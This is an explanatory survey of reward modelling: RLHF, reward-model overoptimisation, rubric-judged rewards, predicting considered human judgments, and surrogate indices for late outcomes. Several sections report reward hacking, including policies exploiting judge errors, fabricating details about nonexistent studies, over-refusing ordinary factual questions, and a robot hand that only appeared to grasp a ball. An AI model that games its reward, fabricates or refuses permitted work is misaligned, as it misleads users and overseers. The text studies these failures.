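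They then trained a reward model on the same ratings, using the article and the summary as input but no reference summary. When they turned the ratings into pairs and used the cross-entropy loss, the model's correlation with human judgment was 0.51, slightly higher than the 0.49 they got by predicting the ratings directly. Training an existing summariser on this reward lowered its ROUGE score a little, from 40.9 to 39.2 on one version of the measure, but raised its average human rating from 1.75 to 2.20. Raters scored the new summary higher for 75% of articles and the old one higher for 15%. This test covered only 20 articles and three raters, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

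RLHF for chat models follows the same pattern. Developers take a language model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on example answers written by people. They then sample pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people which is better, and fit a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward model usually gives one score to the whole answer instead of a reward at every step. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to maximise

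score from the reward model − λ × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their starting point, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A simpler alternative is *best-of-n sampling*, which leaves the language model unchanged, generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score.

### Optimising the reward model too far

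A reward model is itself a proxy, and a policy trained on it for long enough will find answers that the model overrates. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*. Measuring it with people would take a huge number of ratings, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against the proxies and compared the proxy score with the gold score at every stage.

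The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas describe the change in the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α describes the initial gain and β how quickly overoptimisation erodes it. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and disappears at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of about 22,000 gives d = 3, and the gain drops to 0.75. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. However, distances are not comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same improvement.

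Gao and colleagues devised the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of β. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because its gold score started higher, but the score peaked at almost the same distance.

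Independent, normally distributed errors would only slow the gold score's rise, so Gao and colleagues attribute its fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model will keep scoring longer answers higher well beyond the point where extra length helps.

Removing the separate reward model does not avoid overoptimization. Some methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning fits them too. The paper used another model's judgments as a proxy for true quality.

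Collecting fresh comparisons during training helps, as it did in Pong, but the benefit shrinks with each round. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to ten adds as much as going from ten to a hundred. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports diminishing returns from retraining. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tested a reward model that learned only numerical scores from a stronger "expert" model. The policy overoptimised it within 200 training steps in every round, so it needed repeated correction. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written comments was less prone to overoptimisation.

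### Recent measurements of overoptimisation

Recent experiments show that the damage can take a less obvious form than a falling score. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small language models against reward models that agreed with a gold standard on about 80% of held-out pairs. They calculated the share of the proxy's gain that was not real:

unsupported share = 1 − (gain in gold score / gain in proxy score)

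By the end of training, this share was between 41% and 66%, depending on the combination of models. With the usual KL penalty, the gold score levelled off and fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. In one run, the unsupported share grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. Independent, normally distributed errors would have kept the share constant, so the policy was probably learning to exploit particular weaknesses.

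Wang and colleagues identified some of these weaknesses by asking the trained models about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, companies and other things. Models trained against one reward model, built on the Qwen language model, invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before this training. Models trained against another, built on Llama, invented far less, but they also stopped answering most ordinary factual questions, leaving 67% and 98% unanswered and typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. The two reward models had learned from the same pool of comparisons and were equally accurate on held-out pairs. Accuracy on ordinary pairs is therefore a poor guide to how a policy will behave after training against the reward model.

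Occasional checks with a better judge reduced the problem. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy score of a random sample of answers with the gold score and subtracted a penalty if the proxy had overrated the answer by too much. They kept the average penalty constant and found that frequent checks with small penalties worked better than rare checks with large ones, which were barely better than no checks. The more effective approach is therefore harder to use when the better judge is slow or expensive.

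More data also helps less than one might hope. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the improvement that M comparisons can support when the policy may move a KL divergence of K from its starting point. Up to constants, the best achievable gain grows as

√min(log M, K)

A policy that moves much less than log M allows wastes information in the comparisons, while one that moves much further risks overoptimising the proxy. The test of the dependence on M used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. Log M did about as well for that proxy, but the square root fitted better for the larger ones.

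The gain grows very slowly if it is proportional to √log M. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by about 40%, and doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion. Aouad and colleagues did not test the law with human raters or by training a policy, and they chose the stopping point using the gold score, which a designer would not have. But if the law holds more widely, the hundreds or thousands of judgments that a project can collect may already provide a good part of the achievable gain.

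Optimising a proxy can lower the true reward from the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this in a model with so few possible outputs that every quantity can be calculated exactly. When the proxy overrates outputs that are rare at the start, the true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 as optimisation continues. When the proxy's largest error is on an output that is already common, the true reward falls from the beginning, so a designer cannot assume that early optimisation is safe.

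### Written rubrics and model judges

Since 2025, developers have increasingly trained language models on open-ended tasks with a written *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. A second language model, the judge, reads each answer and decides which criteria it meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, usually with a reference answer to work from. In the simplest version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

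reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all weights)

They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a known mistake 0.9. In another version, which produced better results overall, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. The table shows how models trained with different rewards did on 1,000 cases from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. All the rubric rows use the single-score version.

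| Source of the training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's score without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric by people | 34.8% |

On the full benchmark, the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a judge without a rubric. Rubrics are also easier to inspect than a reward model, because a designer can see which criteria an answer met. But GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was the judge in both training and the main evaluation, so the scores could partly reflect judge errors that the policy had learned to exploit.

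Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found such errors with the same judge. They had three stronger models check the criteria for which a policy had newly earned credit during training. In medicine, all three models rejected 39% of the new credits early in training and 65% later. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. Typically the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, inferred a claim that the answer never made, or gave credit for mentioning the right general topic. A stronger judge reduced the share of wrong credits to 15–28%, with no upward trend.

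Using a stronger judge did not solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three strong models to compare answers a model gave before and after it was trained with the stronger judge. The evaluators preferred the trained version on 85.8% of questions when they were given the medical rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they were not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.9 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was on errors and other things to avoid. This is a practical case of the omitted attributes that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, although the evidence for this explanation is correlational and the evaluators were models.

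A weighted sum can also give the same score to an answer that meets the most important criterion and one that misses it. Suppose a rubric for a medical emergency has four criteria: tell the user to call an ambulance (1.0), ask about other symptoms (0.7), mention drinking water (0.3), and avoid misinformation (0.9). An accurate answer that only tells the user to call an ambulance scores 1.9 out of 2.9. An accurate answer that asks about other symptoms and mentions drinking water, but doesn't tell the user to call an ambulance, also scores 1.9.

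*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that after a small medical model was trained on rewards of this kind, its share of HealthBench rubric points rose from 26.6% to 32.1%. Its score on separate physician-written criteria, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Shortening the answers by 42% did not help.

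One remedy is to group the criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the loss. In the ambulance example, if the first and last criteria form a group, the short answer still scores 1.9 but the answer without the ambulance drops to 1.0. A fuller version, which also cancels a group's credit for specified failures such as delaying urgent care, raised the physician-criteria score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The damage depends on the subject, however, since two judges working without a rubric preferred the untrained model in medicine but the trained one in creative writing and dialogue.

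### What the rater can see

These experiments treat the labels from the gold model, or from a stronger judge, as the truth. Gao and colleagues point out that human labels can also differ from what people really want, which their experiments could not measure. Their example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The raters' choices were reasonable given what they saw, so a reward model that predicted those choices perfectly would still have rewarded the hand for appearing to grasp the ball.

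In the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only events they saw in the clip and, for the Atari games, to ignore how the system had got into its situation. This leaves out very little when the task is making a robot run to the right, but most of what matters when a task has no quick measure. A rater who compares two forecasts of the effects of a parking charge can see which is clearer and sounds more plausible, but not what will happen to the shops. More comparisons would make the reward model better at predicting the rater's choice, but the rater would still have only the two forecasts to go on. To choose on better grounds, the rater would need hours to investigate or some way of seeing what happened next.

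## Predicting considered judgments from quick ones

A rater who needs five hours to reach a verdict can give only about eight a week. Evans therefore proposes rewarding a system according to an estimate of that verdict, based partly on quick judgments. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tested the estimation step on two tasks in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. They called their dataset unsuitable, but their reasons are instructive. Language models have since changed the evidence such an estimate can use.

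### Quick judgments as evidence

In an illustration by Evans, Alice considers Mitt Romney's claim that he cut the size of government as governor of Massachusetts. She puts the probability that it is true at 50% after 20 seconds, 20% after about five minutes, and 0% after full research. Bob's estimate rises from 55% to 70%. The model has to predict Alice's final 0% from whichever earlier guesses it has, including Bob's.

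During training, quick guesses can partly make up for the shortage of final verdicts. Once the system is in use, a fresh 20-second guess gives the model some information about a question it may not be able to reason through. The research organisation Ought collaborated on the project, and Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* describes the guesses as noisy labels, or as a way to keep the model from fitting its few slow labels too closely.

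If a slow judgment takes five hours and a fast one 30 seconds, 100 hours of work buy 20 slow judgments, or 10 slow judgments and 6,000 fast ones. Which is better depends on how closely fast judgments track slow ones. Suppose that a designer only wants to know the average slow verdict on a large set of answers. With 20 slow judgments, the variance of the estimate is σ²/20, where σ² is the variance of the verdicts. With the mixture, the designer can fit a line that predicts slow from fast on the ten answers with both, then apply it to all 6,000. Ignoring errors in fitting the line, the variance is about

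σ²(1 − ρ²)/10 + σ²ρ²/6,000

where ρ is the correlation between fast and slow judgments. The mixture wins if ρ is above about 0.71. At ρ = 0.9 it is worth about 52 slow judgments, but at ρ = 0.5 it is worth only 13, fewer than the 20 the designer could have bought.

The correlation between quick and considered judgments also varies from case to case. In an example from Evans and colleagues, a student can tell within 30 seconds that a video lecture is inaudible or off-topic, but may need hours of tracing sources to find its factual errors. A useful model has to learn which quick judgments are reliable.

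A policy could exploit such a predictor, as it can any other reward model. Suppose that evaluators who like a forecast at first sight still approve of it after research 80% of the time. A system that maximises the predicted verdict can learn to write forecasts that make a good first impression, and evaluators may approve of far fewer than 80% of those after research. Evans and his collaborators did not test this, as they measured only prediction and trained no policy.

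### The pilot

The slides describe a pilot with two tasks. In the Fermi task, named after back-of-the-envelope estimation, people judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, for example whether the drive from London to Amsterdam is shorter than 371 miles. They could not look anything up. In the Politifact task, they used a search engine to judge whether a political statement was true, and professional fact-checkers supplied the correct answers. Evans and his collaborators recruited 250 people per task on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for online piecework. Each task had 500 questions and four time limits, up to 320 seconds for Fermi and 540 for Politifact, and the pilot collected 37,562 responses.

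The average of the quickest judgments pointed to the right answer on 59% of Fermi questions, and the average of the slowest on 79%. For Politifact, the figures were 56% and 65%. But people also became more confident with time, and on Politifact their confidence grew faster than their accuracy. Their squared error, which is larger for more confident mistakes, tended to rise. Giving a false statement a probability of 60% produces a squared error of 0.36, while giving it 90% produces 0.81. Even the most accurate fifth of participants stopped improving on Politifact after about 200 seconds.

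The pilot also showed that, for the same amount of human time, models learned more from a mixture of quick and slower judgments than from mostly the quickest ones.

### The 2018 dataset

For the main study, Evans and colleagues used social media to recruit volunteers who wanted to improve their probability judgments. They had not found a way to pay Mechanical Turk workers that encouraged real effort without also encouraging them to look up the Fermi answers.

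| | Fermi | Politifact |
|---|---|---|
| Fast judgment | within 15 seconds | within 30 seconds |
| Medium judgment | 60 seconds more | 90 seconds more |
| Slow judgment | 180 seconds more | 360 seconds more |
| People | 619 | 594 |
| Questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |
| Judgments | 18,577 | 7,974 |

A "slow" judgment therefore took at most four and a quarter minutes for Fermi and eight minutes for Politifact, far less than five hours.

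The models had to predict the probability that a particular person would give at the last time limit. Their loss was the mean squared error:

loss = (1/|T|) Σ [h(q, u, 2) − ĥ(q, u, 2)]²

Here T is the set of question–person pairs in the test, h(q, u, 2) is person u's slow judgment of question q, and ĥ is the prediction. If someone settles on 0.9 and the model predicts 0.7, that pair contributes 0.04.

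To imitate a project with few slow labels, Evans and colleagues hid the slow judgment for 90% of question–person pairs during training (light masking) or 97% (heavy masking). At both levels, they also hid the person's own medium judgment for every test pair, and the fast judgment 80% of the time. In most test cases, the model therefore had no quick guess from the person whose slow judgment it was predicting, and had to rely on other people's answers to the question and that person's answers to other questions. This means the study only partly tested the original idea.

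The table gives the error of each method on the test pairs. Several methods are forms of *collaborative filtering*, which predicts, for example, a person's rating of a film from the ratings of people with similar tastes. The hierarchical regression pools everyone's answers to a question and models how they change over time, ignoring who gave them and how the question is worded.

| Method | Fermi, unmasked | Fermi, heavy | Politifact, unmasked | Politifact, heavy |
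|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.115 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
| Matrix factorisation (SVD) | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| The same, with linear change over time | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.131 | 0.135 |
| Hierarchical regression | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Clairvoyant | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
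| Clairvoyant mean | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

On Fermi, the best error without masking was 29% below that of always guessing 50%. With heavy masking, which removed nearly all the slow labels, it was 19% below, so about two thirds of the improvement remained. This looks promising for using fast judgments, but it would also happen if people's fast and slow answers were much the same. On Politifact, the improvement was only 10% without masking and 7% with heavy masking.

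### Knowing the right answer

The two "clairvoyant" baselines show how much a model would gain from knowing the correct answers. The simple version predicts that everyone gives the correct answer with complete confidence. It does much worse than guessing 50%, because people hedge and make mistakes. If someone gives a true statement a probability of 0.6, the simple version's squared error is 0.16.

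The "clairvoyant mean" version predicts the average probability that people give to true statements or to false ones, depending on which kind it is given. On Politifact it beat every other method. Evans and colleagues concluded that a language model good enough to work out the truth could improve the predictions. They tried several language models of the time, but found it hard to train them on so little data without overfitting.

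Such a model could also predict verdicts on questions that nobody has answered yet, which the hierarchical regression cannot do. But even perfect knowledge of the truth cut the error by only about a fifth compared with guessing 50%. Doing better also requires modeling how a given person reasons and where they go wrong.

### Why the dataset was unsuitable

Fast and slow judgments were too similar. Slow ones were more accurate on average, but by less than Evans and colleagues had hoped. They recommend tasks that require people to do more research, and in which each extra bit of work improves the answer slightly, because otherwise people see no point in continuing.

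Differences between people were also hard to tell from noise. Evans and colleagues ranked participants on a random half of their answers and checked the ranking on the other half. They could not rule out that the best two thirds were equally skilled. The median participant had answered only five questions, choosing each answer from 20 probabilities. Without detectable differences between people, a model can't learn what is distinctive about any one person.

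Finally, with fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the models could not learn which kinds of question people find hard. Millions of questions might be enough, and most of those could have only fast judgments.

The team had planned a third task, in which researchers would judge how useful a machine learning paper was for their own work. These judgments are closer to the considered preferences that a reward function needs, but too few volunteers took part. The team also suggested recording the steps people take while deliberating. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) similarly tracked people's mouse movements while they compared two answers. In 54% of trials, annotators returned to a passage they had already left, but they tended to skip the later part of answers, which a label alone would not show.

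### Language models as predictors of expert judgment

Researchers now have much slower judgments to use. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected professional tasks from 44 occupations, which took experts an average of seven hours. Other experts then compared pieces of finished work without knowing who or what had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Evaluating each AI model took nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or about 2,000 hours of expert time.

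Patwardhan and colleagues also trained a language model to predict these comparisons. They scored a loss as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a win as 1, and defined agreement as one minus the difference between two scores. The automated grader's agreement with experts was 66%, and the experts' agreement with one another was 71%. But the grader, which OpenAI built on GPT-5, agreed less with experts about work by capable OpenAI models. This would be a serious flaw in a reward function, because a developer would often use it to train models related to the grader. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

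Agreement is much higher when experts break a verdict into factual checks. In *MKA* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents on professional tasks, an automated rater matched human verdicts on 96.2% of checks, and human raters matched one another on 99.8%. The checks covered details on which experts rarely disagree, such as computed values and required fields. Open-ended answers to business cases are harder to score consistently. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.54 between automated and human scores. The two scores were within ten percentage points of each other 40% of the time, compared with 46.7% for pairs of human graders.

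Scientific peer review is another source of considered judgments. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compared three language models with human reviewers on 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. It measured how close each reviewer's scores were to the average of the other reviewers' scores, with 1 meaning identical. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.882, a human reviewer scored 0.835, and the other two models scored lower than the humans. This measure favours cautious scores, since a reviewer who gave every paper a middling mark would rarely be far from the average. Claude also ranked a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

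Other comparisons found weaknesses near the top of the scale, where a policy in training would end up. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), human reviewers rated papers chosen for talks higher than those chosen for posters, but no model reproduced this difference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that human reviewers gave ICLR papers an average score of 4.3, while a GPT model gave 6.8 and two other models gave 7.9. The models' scores also varied much less than the human reviewers' scores.

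Human inconsistency limits how well any model can predict people's judgments. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI answers after three days and chose the same side only 68% of the time. If each person has a usual preference and expresses it with probability p on each occasion, they make the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 when p = 0.8. A model that always predicted each person's usual preference would then match a single recorded choice 80% of the time. Averaging several slow judgments of each comparison would give a steadier target, but collecting them would take several times as much work.

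### Simulating the deliberation

Evans and colleagues also suggested that a model could try to imitate the process of deliberation instead of predicting where it ends. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) compared such a simulation with a real deliberation from 2017, in which a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among panel members who took a side, the share in favour of resuming was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after studying the issue, and 59.2% after a three-day discussion session.

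The researchers created 498 simulated citizens from real survey records and had them read summaries of both sides and debate in groups of six. The researchers ran this simulation with six language models. Before reading anything, between 29% and 89% of the simulated citizens favoured resuming, depending on the model. After the debates, support for resuming was between 31% and 49%, and a majority favoured halting in all six simulations.

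The debates looked reasonable. In related experiments on other policy questions, simulated citizens gave reasons, responded to one another and often changed sides, but their final positions were nearly the same when they could not see anyone else's contributions. The models also had information about how the real panel had decided, but this did not help them simulate the panel. The simulated debate was much simpler than the real session, which had experts and moderators, and each simulated citizen had only five personal details. Jang and colleagues suggest using such debates to bring out arguments for people to consider, not to replace the public.

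Discussion between models may still improve answers to questions that have an independent standard of correctness. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), three small models from different companies discussed their answers. On four kinds of task, including matching an expert's evaluation, discussion gave better results than simply combining the models' separate answers.

### Helping people judge what they could not check alone

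AI can also reduce the work of making slow judgments by doing part of the evaluator's research. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from AI answers, which people marked as accurate or inaccurate. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an AI system that searched the web. The system answered each question 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid answers that agreed with the majority.

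On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of human raters 71.3%. Giving those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When the raters could also see the AI's search results and selected quotations, the accuracy of their majority vote on the 280 sentences rose to 84.5%, and overall accuracy to 91.3%.

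Showing raters more of the AI's work made their judgments worse. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdict were more accurate than unaided raters when the AI was right, but less accurate when it was wrong. Evidence without a verdict raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and did not lower it where the AI was wrong. In a later round, when the raters had become more skilled with practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced their accuracy.

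Other papers report similar difficulties. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of human judges with access to an AI that is usually right, and also concludes that useful help is hard to provide. Jain and colleagues could measure accuracy only because careful human raters had already established the right answers. Their results are weaker evidence about work that nobody can check, which is where designers most want assisted judgments.

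### When more thought does not give a better verdict

The approach assumes that slow judgments are more trustworthy than quick ones. The pilot's Politifact results cast some doubt on this, since people's squared error tended to rise with more time. Preferences may have the same problem. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) cites a 1991 paper by Wilson and Schooler whose title states that introspection can reduce the quality of preferences and decisions.

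Extra time can also change a verdict without clearly improving it. According to *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), people who have to wait before answering rely more on a rule's literal wording when they judge whether someone broke it, possibly because the delay lets them suppress an immediate moral reaction. For example, after a delay, more people might say that a driver who entered a park to reach an injured child broke the park's ban on vehicles. A designer who treats the delayed answer as correct is choosing a more literal reading of rules, and the delay does not justify that choice.

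Longer reasoning by a language model is no safer as a substitute for considered judgment. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o scored lower on acting in line with eight of ten values when it reasoned before answering. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) points out that a long visible chain of reasoning encourages trust, which is misplaced if the reasoning does not reduce bias.

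A designer can partly test whether more time improves judgments by collecting them at several time limits, as Evans and colleagues did, and using questions whose answers later become known. This check isn't available for matters of taste or value. One possible test there is to show people their earlier and later verdicts, with the reasons for each, and ask whether they still prefer the later one.

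### Whose deliberation counts

In Evans's illustration, the slow judgment belongs to one person, Alice, which is appropriate for advice to her. But a town's parking charges affect shopkeepers, commuters and residents, who may disagree even after months of study, so the designer has to decide whose judgments to collect and how to combine them. People's judgments also depend on whom they deliberate with. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) cites Cass Sunstein's finding that discussion among like-minded people makes their opinions more extreme.

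*Deliberative polls* are one attempt at a fair procedure. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced material, have them discuss it in small groups and question opposing experts, then survey them again. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used four such polls as a standard for considered opinion. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six language models, some about policy proposals from the polls and others, as a control group, about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average and shifted average opinion on the proposals in broadly the same directions as deliberation had in the polls. The control group showed no such pattern.

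This suggests that a ten-minute conversation might be used to predict what a deliberating public would conclude. But one of the polls' main effects was to narrow the average gap between Democrats and Republicans, by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, and the conversations left that gap almost unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues also advise against training models to match the polls, since a model could produce the same shifts in opinion by quite different means.

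A better procedure can make a panel's verdict on parking charges fairer and better informed, but the panel is still forecasting the effect on the shops, and a year of trading figures can show that the forecast was wrong.

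## Rewarding actions whose results arrive late

Some results arrive late but don't need a panel to judge them, such as a year's trading figures, a wholesaler's quarterly profit, or the number of readers who still use a news service after six months. To train a system on such results, a designer has to estimate them early and work out how much each action contributed.

### Predicting the late result from early measurements

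Online platforms face this problem constantly. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, in which some users get a change and others do not. A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months, but the platforms care about results over a quarter or a year. For example, a platform might want to know how a new ranking algorithm will affect the number of daily users in six months, when it has only a week of data on clicks, comments and return visits.

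A *surrogate* is an early measurement that helps predict a later outcome. Athey and colleagues proposed combining several surrogates into a *surrogate index*. Analysts fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early measurements, using past records that contain both. They then apply the model to everyone in a new experiment and estimate the long-term effect as the difference between the two groups' average predictions.

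Suppose that a news service predicts a reader's visits in the sixth month from their first week, and finds that

index = 0.2 × clicks + 1.0 × saves

A new layout adds one click per reader but reduces saves by 0.5 per reader. With weights of 0.2 for clicks and 1.0 for saves, the index changes by 0.2 × 1 − 1.0 × 0.5 = −0.3, so the service should expect fewer visits even though clicks have risen.

The index can also serve as a reward function. Because it is a sum, the service can give each story 0.2 for a click and 1.0 for a save, and a reinforcement learning system that maximises these rewards also maximises the index. This is a crude form of credit assignment, because a story gets credit for its own clicks and saves but not for making the reader more or less interested in the next story.

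*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested an index of this kind on revenue over 18 months. After the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on the revenue that eventually came in. By contrast, policies trained directly on the first one to six months of revenue did not detectably improve on the status quo. In 2024, Yang and colleagues made a harder comparison, against a policy trained on the true outcome. Sigerson and colleagues note that the index gave similar results, but that the test had little statistical power to find a difference.

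### How the index fails

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind the method. The central one, *surrogacy*, is

A ⊥ Y | S, X

where A is the action, Y the late outcome, S the early measurements, and X whatever the service knew about the person beforehand. The formula means that for someone with known S and X, learning which action the service took tells us nothing more about Y. In other words, the action can affect the late outcome only through the early measurements.

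A layout with slightly misleading headlines could violate this assumption. Readers might click and save as much as before in the first week, then gradually lose trust in the service. The index would stay the same even though visits in the sixth month fell.

Adding more early measurements makes it more likely that the index captures every route from action to outcome. But *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that surrogacy can fail even then, if something unobserved influences both the early measurements and the outcome. Free time is a likely example, since people with more of it both save more stories and visit more often. Suppose the index counts each save as 1.0 extra visits, but a save causes only 0.3 and the other 0.7 reflects free time. A change that adds one save and loses three clicks then raises the index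 by 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 but lowers actual visits by 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, a reversal statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*.

The method also assumes that the relationship in the old data still holds for the new users and the new action. One workshop participant gave an example of how this can fail. Activity after 7 days may have predicted activity after 60 days in past experiments, but a platform that sends everyone a notification every seventh day raises the 7-day figure without the usual effect on the 60-day figure. This is a serious problem for reinforcement learning, which can overoptimise the index just as it overoptimises a reward model.

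The evidence is fairly reassuring for ordinary product decisions. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used Netflix experiments to compare an index based on 14 days of data with effects measured at 63 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. However, the index identified as few as 65% of the changes that had a clear benefit at 63 days. Both figures can be true because clear benefits are uncommon. If the index misses 35% of them and disagrees with the later measurement only 5% of the time overall, clear benefits can make up at most about one case in seven.

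The workshop participants also agreed that early and late effects rarely point in opposite directions, but they named content quality as one of the exceptions. Sigerson and colleagues give several examples. Facebook removed some quality terms, including one against clickbait, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts displayed, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than the comparison group's after three months. In both cases, a system rewarded on the first few weeks would have learned not to rank for quality, even though doing so increased use later.

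A platform can estimate the index's weights from past experiments instead of from users' histories, so that hidden causes such as free time don't mislead it. This requires at least as many long experiments as the index has measurements, and few companies have that many. Chance differences between groups can also distort the weights. If one group happens to contain keener users, its early and late figures will both be high, so the two will seem related even in a dummy experiment where nothing changed. One solution is to split each experiment's users at random, then measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other. The participants still concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that even a few are valuable for checking an index.

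### Dividing a result among many steps

Some results apply to a whole sequence of actions, with no click or save to score each action separately. In *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qian, Weng and Tan (2023) train a neural network to divide such a result among the steps. In the simplest case, the network assigns a reward to each step, and training adjusts these rewards until their total matches the score for the whole run.

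Suppose a run with steps A and B scores 3, one with A and C scores 5, and one with B and C scores 4. The only rewards that fit all three are A = 2, B = 1 and C = 3. If A and B had always occurred together, it would have been impossible to work out their separate rewards from the scores, so the method needs varied runs. Qian and colleagues alternate between fitting the rewards and training the policy, because the rewards only need to be accurate for the kind of run the current policy produces. They used simulators, which can produce as many complete runs as needed, whereas a news service that gets one result per reader per year has far less data to fit.

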